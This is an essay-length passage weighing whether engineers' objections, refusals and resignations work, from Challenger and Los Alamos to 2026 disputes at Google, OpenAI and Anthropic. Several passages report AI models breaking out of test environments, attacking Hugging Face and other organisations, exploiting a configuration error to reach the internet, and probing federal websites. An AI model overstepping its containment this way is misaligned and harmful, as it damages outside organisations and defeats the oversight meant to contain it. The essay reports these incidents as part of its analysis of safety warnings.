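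The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the archives for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and concluded that by 1986 NASA and Thiokol no longer saw a damaged seal as a reason to stop flying. Her account differs from the familiar one, in which managers who knew of the danger overrode their engineers to keep to a schedule. Engineers had found unexpected damage to an O-ring as early as 1981. They analysed it, decided that the joint still had a margin of safety and approved the next flight. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted and approved that too. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

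According to Vaughan, the managers on the telephone that night were following their usual rules. NASA expected engineers to support a recommendation with numbers, and that night's recommendation contradicted Thiokol's earlier assurances that the joint was an acceptable risk. The engineers had helped to give those assurances. This explains why experienced people who did not want anyone to die found the warning unconvincing. It also means that the most important failure happened several years earlier, when nobody faced a launch the next morning.

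Vaughan's account is the better guide to how the danger built up, but it is less convincing about the half-hour in Utah. Mason's remark to Lund makes sense only if he thought a manager would answer differently from an engineer, and no new data had arrived to change either answer. Schedule pressure and a gradually lowered safety standard could easily have worked together. NASA's managers also came to accept pieces of foam striking the shuttle during launch, and in 2003, seventeen years after the loss of Challenger, foam damage destroyed Columbia.

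### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to change a contract that his company had not yet signed. He began campaigning in January 2026, after US Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. His campaign soon widened to include the Pentagon's demand that AI companies accept "all lawful use" of their models.

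Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred research engineers resigned, but might give way if one person it could not replace threatened to. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to act, and about 250 colleagues signed it. In March Dean also signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon for punishing it after it refused similar terms. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that Google employees' signatures had made some officials more worried that the company would back out of a deal. So the campaign may have delayed the contract a little, though there is no good evidence of how long.

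During his holidays, Turner wrote a 25-page framework for Google to offer as a counterproposal. It ruled out targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts and could delay one by up to ten days. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule the body, but the company would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. Experts in military and surveillance law praised the framework and suggested improvements.

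Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the framework directly to Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to junior colleagues, who liked it but said he would not hear back for months. The Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July to accept the new terms. Turner asked the two senior staff to at least decide whether Hassabis should look at the framework again, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They read his message and did not reply. Google signed that month, and Turner found out from a group chat.

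Throughout March, senior managers at Google told Turner that the leadership shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner wrote a memo explaining why he thought the leadership would sign, but he doesn't seem to have persuaded any of the managers. They may have believed what they said, but their assurances gave other worried employees a reason to wait.

Hassabis has said that "nothing's changed about our principles", although he co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that dropped Google's bans on AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. He argues that the company has to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. He is sceptical of formal oversight boards, which he thinks "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and would rather have a say himself when a safety question arises. His doubt is reasonable, since colleagues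 on a board would have faced much the same pressures as he did. Turner answers that overruling a board would at least have left a record.

The story comes mainly from Turner, who accepts that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would probably have won at least one binding limit. That is a guess, since Pichai might have refused anyway. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that other insiders described a damaging internal fight over defence contracts. Dean left Google on 5 August, and Turner notes that no public information links Dean's departure to the Pentagon contract.

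Turner had left on 9 June. His shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, concludes that society cannot rely on ethical people to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

### Warnings about testing at OpenAI

The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives in 2026 had a narrower complaint than Turner's. They thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, which made it harder to judge their capabilities and keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. Months later, OpenAI's models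 broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

The *New York Times* had seen the emails, so the account of the exchange does not rely on anyone's memory. It is less clear that the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own technical report gives some support to the idea. In it, OpenAI conceded that with hindsight "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

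A Chinese account of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes the company's reply. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every security report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He accepted that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some development work to strengthen security. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

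Staff had raised other security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They warned, for example, that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories. Will DePue, a former researcher there, wrote that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. This may describe their incentives accurately, but unmonitored tests are no less risky when competitors are moving fast.

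In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's measurements and user trials looked good, and it went ahead. It withdrew the update three days later and admitted the mistake, as reported in FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Like Boisjoly, the testers had sound judgement but could not quantify their concerns.

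An employee can be free to object and still have no effect. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI employees could disagree openly about safety until the company dismissed the three of them in the autumn. OpenAI's position is that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

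### Objections that worked

Richard Feynman's warning about uranium at Oak Ridge is an early example of a successful internal objection. He reported a specific physical danger and had the authority of Los Alamos behind him.

A later NASA case is a closer comparison with Challenger. During a shuttle launch in November 2008, a piece of metal broke off a valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas. The other valves compensated and the crew were safe, so managers could have accepted the damage as another harmless anomaly. But engineers could not rule out that a larger fragment would pierce a pipe on the next flight, by the shuttle Discovery. According to NASA's own case study, a review on 20 February 2009 lasted nearly 14 hours and ended with a decision to postpone the launch. Engineers used the delay to find a way to detect tiny cracks in the valves, and Discovery flew safely on 15 March.

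The Discovery engineers had less evidence of danger than Boisjoly did, but they did not have to prove that the shuttle would fail. After the loss of Columbia, NASA had given engineers and safety officials outside the shuttle programme independent formal authority, and managers at the review asked for dissenting views. On the scale for judging refusals, the engineers' objection delayed the work and changed its terms, because Discovery flew with valves that engineers had checked for cracks.

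Two possible successes at AI companies are less certain. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). 凤凰网 attributes these concerns to researchers but does not specify whether they worked for OpenAI. The attacks on outside organisations had also become a public scandal by then, which made it much harder for executives to dismiss a warning they might have dismissed in the spring.

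Turner reports that Google apparently stopped bidding for a military drone contract because of an internal ethics review. He takes this as evidence that the review can sometimes block a project. But he worries that an "all lawful use" contract gives reviewers nothing to block, since the customer never has to tell them about a particular weapon.

### What differed between the cases

| Case | Who could decide | Time available | Evidence | Allies with authority |
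| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szilard's petition | Truman, who never saw it | Less than three weeks | Moral and political argument, and a poll | None who pressed the case |
| Challenger | Thiokol's managers, then NASA | One night | Tests and past damage, but no estimate of the risk | McDonald, whom others could bypass |
| Turner's framework | Pichai | Unknown, but July at the latest | Legal analysis and draft contract terms | Dean, who gave some public support |
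| OpenAI emails | Senior executives | Until the planned release | Specific gaps in monitoring | None reported |
| Discovery | The managers at the review | As long as they chose to allow | A broken valve, but no estimate of the risk at first | Engineers and safety officials with independent authority |

Objections could fail even when the objector had good evidence or knew who would make the decision. Boisjoly had more good evidence than the Discovery engineers, and he lost. Turner knew who the decision-maker was, and the OpenAI employees wrote directly to people who could have acted, but they failed too.

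The cases differ most clearly in what would happen if nobody settled the argument. The bombing, Challenger's launch, the Google contract and OpenAI's tests would all go ahead unless someone in charge stopped them. Groves could therefore block a petition by keeping it on his desk, and Google's policy staff could block a framework by not answering a message. Discovery could not fly until reviewers approved it, so an unresolved doubt kept it on the ground. An ally with authority helps mainly by forcing such a pause. Someone without that ally can at least ask a named manager for a written answer by a set date, which makes it harder for the manager to reject the objection by ignoring it.

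Five cases are too few to prove this, and the comparison favours technical objections. Everyone at NASA wanted Discovery to come back safely, so the engineers only had to show their managers a threat to its safety. Turner wanted Google to risk losing a customer and angering the government for a principle that its leaders had stopped putting in writing. Giving someone like him a veto would also let a few employees hold up a lawful contract that an elected government wanted. His framework mostly avoided this problem by letting the review body impose a short delay but not a veto.

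### Evidence on internal reporting systems

Many companies also have hotlines that let an employee go around her own manager. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of more than a million reports from a firm that runs such systems for American companies. They found that companies whose employees used the system more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 summary of the research, they reported that a company with clearly higher use than typical had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

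Stubben and Welch found a correlation after allowing for other differences between firms, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The finding is still evidence against treating few hotline reports as good news. Employees may be silent because nothing is wrong or because they expect nobody to act.

Hotlines are also designed for problems such as harassment, theft or false accounts, which make up many of the reports they receive. An investigator can check such conduct against a rule, and senior managers often did not know about it and would rather stop it. At Volkswagen, however, the engineers' superiors had heard what the software did and approved it. Turner objected to a lawful contract that Google's leaders wanted, so a compliance officer who received his complaint would have had no broken rule to investigate.

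## Refusing or resigning alone

An engineer whose objection has failed can still refuse to do the work. She can do this without allies and even if her employer has broken no rule, though she may need savings or another job. Her refusal may not change what her employer builds, because the employer can usually find someone else.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

When Germany invaded Poland in 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was working in Liverpool under James Chadwick. Rotblat's wife, Tola, was still in Warsaw. He had realised early that year that fission might make a bomb possible, and the idea appalled him. By November he was more afraid that German scientists would build one, so he asked Chadwick to let him start research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he justified the work to himself as deterrence. When the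 British team moved to Los Alamos, its members had to become British citizens. Rotblat refused, because he planned to return to Poland after the war and rebuild science teaching there. General Groves made an exception for him, and he arrived early in 1944.

Rotblat told the rest of the story in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, which the museum excerpts in *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he was living with the Chadwicks when Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt Groves was betraying an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr added to his doubts. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West.

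Groves's remark shook Rotblat, but he did not leave then. Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, worked out from the general's diary that the dinner probably took place in the last week of March 1944, about eight months before Rotblat asked to go. Rotblat said in a later interview that the size of the American effort had soon convinced him that Germany was unlikely to succeed, but he could not rule out that the Germans would find a short cut. In late 1944 Chadwick told him of an intelligence report that Germany was not working on a bomb. That removed his reason for being there, and a few days later he asked to leave.

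When Chadwick passed on the request, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed him a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the file, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by visiting a friend in Santa Fe, though Chadwick had given him permission. The agents had also invented conversations, with dates that let him easily prove them false. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless, yet insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife.

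He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing his research notes and letters had disappeared from the train to New York, and he never got it back. In March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola at the Belzec extermination camp.

Rotblat could not discuss his decision with colleagues at the time, but he pieced together their reasons for staying from earlier and later conversations. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. These scientists wanted to wait for the first test before joining any debate about using the bomb, which left them three weeks before it was used. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the debate until after the war. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Nobody surveyed the scientists at Los Alamos,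 but Rotblat's impression was that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed than his essay suggests. In its original version he warned that he had left out "extraneous personal elements", which were not necessarily unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home and see their old boss, a Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British from the British team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Brown also points out that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would join the British bomb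 programme.

If Brown is right, this explains why Chadwick let Rotblat go so readily, but not why none of the others who had joined because they feared Germany asked to leave. Rotblat had a clear reason for joining, and he acted within days of learning that it no longer applied.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb project. He was one physicist among many, and the secrecy imposed on him kept his example from influencing anyone else. Robert Wilson, for example, did not know that anyone had stopped working on the bomb. Rotblat's reasons seem not to have been public until 1985.

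After the war Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of his time campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein on the danger of nuclear war. Two years later he helped organise a meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences that followed let Soviet and Western scientists discuss arms control privately, and many people credit them with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

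Rotblat probably didn't have to leave Los Alamos to help found Pugwash, which may have done more good than any resignation could have. Physicists who had stayed until the end also joined. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how, after Hiroshima, many scientists tried to prevent such a thing from happening again by forming the groups that became the Federation of American Scientists. Rotblat claimed little credit for his foresight. Forty years later he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

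### Refusing before the work starts

People who decline to join a project avoid having to ask permission to leave. Max Born turned down gas work in the First World War, and Isidor Rabi chose radar work over the deputy's job at Los Alamos. Neither man had a spy file opened on him or lost his papers. Both also had other war work to offer, which made it harder to call them disloyal. Born later signed the 1955 manifesto.

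Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War. When a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a technical paper from that period for work on guided missiles, he refused. *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter of refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that the atomic bomb had shown scientists what happens when they give information to people they don't trust to use it. He also argued that guided missiles would be good only for killing foreign civilians indiscriminately. That claim was too sweeping, since later missiles could hit a single building, and countries use some missiles to shoot down incoming ones.

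Wiener conceded that the company could get the paper elsewhere if it tried hard enough, so his refusal was a formal protest. He was still glad of it because it let him raise the issue. A refusal can therefore be worth making even when the employer can get the work some other way, as long as somebody hears about it.

### The arithmetic of replacement

A short formula can express the replacement argument. Let H be the harm that follows from one person's taking part, compared with leaving her post empty. If she refuses, there is a chance p that the employer replaces her. Let s be the harm the replacement does as a share of what she would have done, so that s is 0.95 for someone slightly less effective and 1.2 for someone who does 20% more harm. The expected harm after she refuses is H × p × s. Refusing therefore prevents

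H − (H × p × s) = H × (1 − p × s)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula and don't describe any real job.

| H | p | s | Expected harm if she refuses | Harm her refusal prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 108 | −8 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

In the top row, the employer will very probably find someone almost as good, but refusing still prevents about a seventh of the harm, mostly because there is a 10% chance that nobody takes the job. In the bottom row, the employer has an even chance of finding a replacement, and refusing prevents more than half of the harm.

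A refusal makes matters worse only if p × s is greater than 1, where p is the probability that someone else takes the job and s is the harm that person would do divided by the harm the refuser would have done. Since p can't exceed 1, the replacement must be more harmful than the person who refused. In Bernard Williams's example, an older chemist tells George that if he turns down a job in weapons research, it will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously.

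H includes only the harm that one person's work adds. A physicist at Los Alamos could not count all the deaths at Hiroshima in his H, because most of the bomb would have existed without him. Kurt Prüfer's share of the work at Topf was much larger, and he would have been harder to replace. Alex Turner focused on Jeff Dean at Google for a similar reason.

The formula also applies to work that does good. If a country needs a missile to defend itself, H is negative, and an engineer who refuses to build it causes a loss. In the top row that loss would be 14.5, so a mistaken refusal also does less harm when the engineer is easy to replace.

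The formula has no separate term for delay, but s can sometimes include it. Suppose a war will last another 24 months, and the employer needs three months to find a replacement who is 95% as effective. If the harm depends on the number of months worked, s falls from 0.95 to about 0.83. If p stays at 0.9, the harm prevented rises from 14.5 to about 25. A three-month delay matters much less for a weapon that will remain in use for decades.

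Other effects are harder to put into numbers:

- **Example.** One refusal may encourage others, or at least make them expect company. The experiments on the replacement argument suggest that such expectations matter.
- **Lost influence.** A conscientious engineer who leaves can no longer report faults or argue against the next contract.
- **Other work.** She may do something useful elsewhere, as Rabi did with radar, and her replacement leaves some other job vacant.
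- **Integrity.** A person may have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on who else would take the job, as Williams thought George did.

An honest estimate of what refusing or resigning would achieve will often be too uncertain to decide whether to do it. An engineer can then reasonably give more weight to integrity, particularly if the work is gravely wrong. But she should admit that integrity is her reason, and not claim that her departure will stop the project.

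### Who takes immoral jobs, and what they earn

The formula takes p and s as given, but they depend partly on how many other people object. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied this in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), using surveys, administrative wage data and laboratory experiments. They found that work people regard as immoral tends to pay more. The wage data alone could not prove that immorality caused the higher pay, since an unpopular industry may also be more profitable or offer less secure jobs. But immoral work still paid more in the laboratory, where the researchers could control for such differences.

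They also measured how much people disliked acting immorally. Those who disliked it least were more likely to end up doing the immoral work in the laboratory, and outside the laboratory they had a relatively stronger preference for jobs that others considered immoral.

If these results hold for engineers, a refusal has a small effect even when the employer fills the post. Each refusal shrinks the pool of recruits, so the employer may have to raise pay. One refusal will hardly affect a wealthy company or a government at war, but refusals by most of a profession may.

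Because people choose their own jobs, someone who leaves on moral grounds will probably be replaced by a person with fewer scruples. This matters more in jobs that give more freedom. A callous operator at Oak Ridge would have separated no more uranium than a kind one. But replacing a reluctant engineer at Topf with someone like Fritz Sander, who designed a furnace the SS had not asked for, could raise s above 1.

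High pay is weak evidence that many people object to a job. AI companies pay very well for researchers with rare skills, and they would do so even if everyone approved of the work.

### Sofia Liguori and Google's military contracts

Unlike Rotblat, who had to keep quiet about his reasons, Sofia Liguori told her whole laboratory why she was leaving. She had joined Google DeepMind in 2023, attracted by its reputation for research, and first worked on AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. Biddle reported that her doubts began when she learned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel. She stopped work after the Pentagon agreement in April 2026, and in October she resigned with a letter urging her colleagues to "stay human".

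She wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would benefit society overall. She thought a world in which AI cut waste and cleaned up power grids was a fantasy, and that racing to deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in the present world would be a "net evil". So she objected to the kind of general-purpose AI that Google was building, as well as to the two contracts.

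By the formula, her departure probably prevented very little military harm, because Google has many research engineers and the work she was hired for was unrelated to weapons. Leaving may even have done some harm, if her replacement was worse at saving electricity. Her case for leaving would have been stronger if she had worked on Gemini, which the armed forces use.

On the scale for judging refusals, her resignation counts as one that left the work unaffected, because there is no sign that Google changed either contract in response. The clearest result was the executive's promise in November not to enforce the non-disparagement agreement against critics who had left. Google gives up little by making this promise, and a later executive could withdraw it, but it makes going public less risky for the next person who leaves.

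Her refusal is also compatible with the principle that elected governments should decide what weapons they buy. Liguori, an Italian living in London, withdrew her own labour and gave her reasons, but she didn't try to stop the Pentagon from using anything. Someone who thinks both contracts were right can still accept that she was free to do this, just as a voter who supports a war can accept that some people won't enlist.

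### Jacob Coxon and the September slowdown

A resignation at Anthropic six weeks earlier seemed to have achieved far more. Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. In seven posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The announcement drew 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

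Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole company. If Anthropic stopped, less careful rivals would continue, so s would be greater than 1 and stopping would make things worse. Coxon didn't deny that this could be true of a company acting alone. He wanted the companies to agree to slow down together, possibly with a temporary ban on making models more capable, so that no company would give another the lead by holding back.

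Senior colleagues largely agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from within the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models before the end of the month.

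It is tempting to conclude that one researcher's resignation slowed down the industry. The order of events makes that much less likely.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI halts some of its research work |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is keeping its largest planned run on hold |
| 7 September | A warning by OpenAI's chief scientist against racing ahead is already in circulation |
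| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident in which a Claude model reached outside systems during a test |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman agrees |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces the second pause |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

The August announcement is the best evidence, because OpenAI published it three weeks before Coxon left. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the newest models meant for release. Many other tasks involving Astra were also waiting for stricter security. OpenAI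 was therefore already slowing down, at considerable cost, for reasons unrelated to Coxon.

OpenAI's leaders were already talking about slowing down. On 7 September, Willison (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that racing forward "at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who grasped the stakes. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published the day Coxon resigned, reported that Pachocki hoped the whole industry would slow down.

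The immediate cause of the September pause was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the public first heard of it on 25 September. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

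Anyone relying on news reports could easily mistake what triggered OpenAI's pause in training, because the pause began before it was announced. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. By OpenAI's own dates, training had already been paused for five days by then.

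OpenAI might still have reacted less strongly if Coxon hadn't drawn so much attention to the risks. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the companies to slow down, and his posts probably added to that pressure. But OpenAI had adopted stricter rules in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that month that staff had to pause a training run if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. Halting all training of the most capable models went further than that rule required, so public pressure may have made the pause longer or broader, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

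Coxon's influence on Amodei's essay is more plausible, because the essay appeared four days after the resignation and Amodei responded to Coxon by name. But Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident in between, and a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company probably took longer than four days to prepare. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing and bluntness. Dated drafts or internal messages from before 8 September could settle the question, but Anthropic has not published any.

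Coxon wrote that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between American companies more viable. The incidents showed executives a danger to their own businesses. By resigning, Coxon gave the public a simple account of that danger from someone who had worked at both companies, and led other insiders to confirm it.

Coxon's refusal did not stop the work he had left. Amodei planned to keep building models, more slowly and with more outside checks, and Anthropic had earlier dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Judging by what Anthropic went on to build, Coxon's refusal had no effect on the work, or at most helped it continue on slightly different terms. If he contributed to the wider slowdown, that was a later effect, and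 he shares the credit with the incidents and with executives who already held similar views.

Coxon got a sympathetic essay from his chief executive, Amodei, and Liguori didn't get one from hers. This may be because Amodei could agree with Coxon without giving up a customer or reversing a policy, while Google's leaders would have had to reconsider two military contracts to agree with Liguori. The difference may also be because Coxon's warning was about everyone's survival and came when AI agents were breaking into real systems.

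Elected politicians were less receptive to a slowdown. Coxon had objected that such a gamble should not start from "a private company's Slack", the chat system its staff use for everyday decisions, which is an argument for giving the public more say. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown. Someone who thinks elected governments should set the pace could fairly side with Trump here, although nothing he said obliged any particular researcher to keep working.

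Coxon ended by asking researchers at other laboratories whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. A single researcher who took his advice would be as easy to replace as he was, but the companies would find it much harder to replace several hundred.

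## Refusing together

An employer that can easily replace one engineer may struggle to replace fifty. Suppose a project needs 20 specialists, and the company employs 25 who could do the work and could hire ten more. The first 15 refusals leave the project fully staffed, but each refusal after that leaves another post empty. Whether an engineer's refusal achieves anything therefore depends on how many others refuse, which she can't know unless they tell her.

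A group also protects its members, because dismissing several hundred people would damage the employer's work. A few dozen people may be too few to be protected this way. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Colleagues can also see a group's refusal more easily. Most of Milgram's participants stopped giving shocks after watching two others refuse, and a public list of names might likewise lead an engineer who thought she was alone to refuse.

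Signing a list often only registers an objection, though. Staff who ask their managers to turn down a contract usually keep working whatever the answer. During the Cold War, two groups of scientists went further and promised that they themselves would not do the work.

### The Göttingen declaration of 1957

In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told journalists that tactical nuclear weapons were little more than a development of artillery, and that his country's forces needed modern weapons too. On 12 April, eighteen of the country's leading nuclear physicists replied in a public declaration from Göttingen. They included Max Born, Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn. Hahn had helped carry out gas attacks in the First World War.

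The physicists, who understood nuclear weapons better than Adenauer did, corrected him by writing that a single tactical bomb could do about as much damage as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. They argued that a small country like West Germany would be safest if it gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily, and declared that none of them would help to make, test or use such weapons. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace at the time, and they did not tell the great powers what to do.

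Adenauer complained that the question had little to do with physics and required knowledge the eighteen did not have. Within a week he received five of them. The two sides then announced that the government did not plan to make nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the physicists for help. Adenauer conceded nothing by this, since West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make them. In September he won an absolute majority in the federal election. The next March parliament voted to equip the army with missiles and aircraft that could carry American warheads, which stayed in American custody.

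The physicists' refusal therefore did not affect the actual policy. It might have mattered more if the government had tried to build a bomb, because the eighteen were a large share of the country's senior physicists in the field. West German ministers held secret talks with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958 about jointly developing nuclear weapons, until Charles de Gaulle ended them. But French physicists could have done much of that work. The declaration's clearest effect was on public opinion, since it encouraged a mass movement against nuclear arms.

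### The pledge against missile-defence money

In 1985, the year David Parnas resigned from the panel on missile-defence software, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois asked colleagues to sign a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By the middle of 1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

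The organisers objected because they thought a shield that could protect the population was not feasible, and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. They also believed the government wanted famous universities involved partly to impress Congress, so they could deny the programme that prestige by staying out, even if others did the research.

The SDI office still had more applications from universities than it could fund, and most of its money went to companies and weapons laboratories, where few people had signed. Many signatories gave up little by signing, because they worked in fields that would never have received SDI money. In the invented example, they were mostly outside the pool of 35. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than President Reagan requested, though the research continued. The pledge may have contributed to the lower funding by showing that so many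 physicists doubted the programme, but Congress was also worried about the budget deficit and a treaty limiting missile defences.

### Project Maven

The best-known success came from people doing the work. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Employees discovered the contract early in 2018, and roughly 4,000 of them signed a petition against it. At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In June the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

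Press reports at the time described a smaller group of nine influential cloud engineers who refused to build an "air gap" for Google. An air gap physically separates a customer's computers from the internet, and Google needed one to bid for sensitive military work. Managers postponed the feature, and Google built one later.

Other suppliers took over Google's work on Maven, probably after some delay. The Next Web names Palantir, a data-analysis company, as the successor, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) says Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. They could both be right, because Maven grew into a programme with many contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), the split with Google set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI, and defence officials criticised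 Google for failing to support national security while continuing to work in China.

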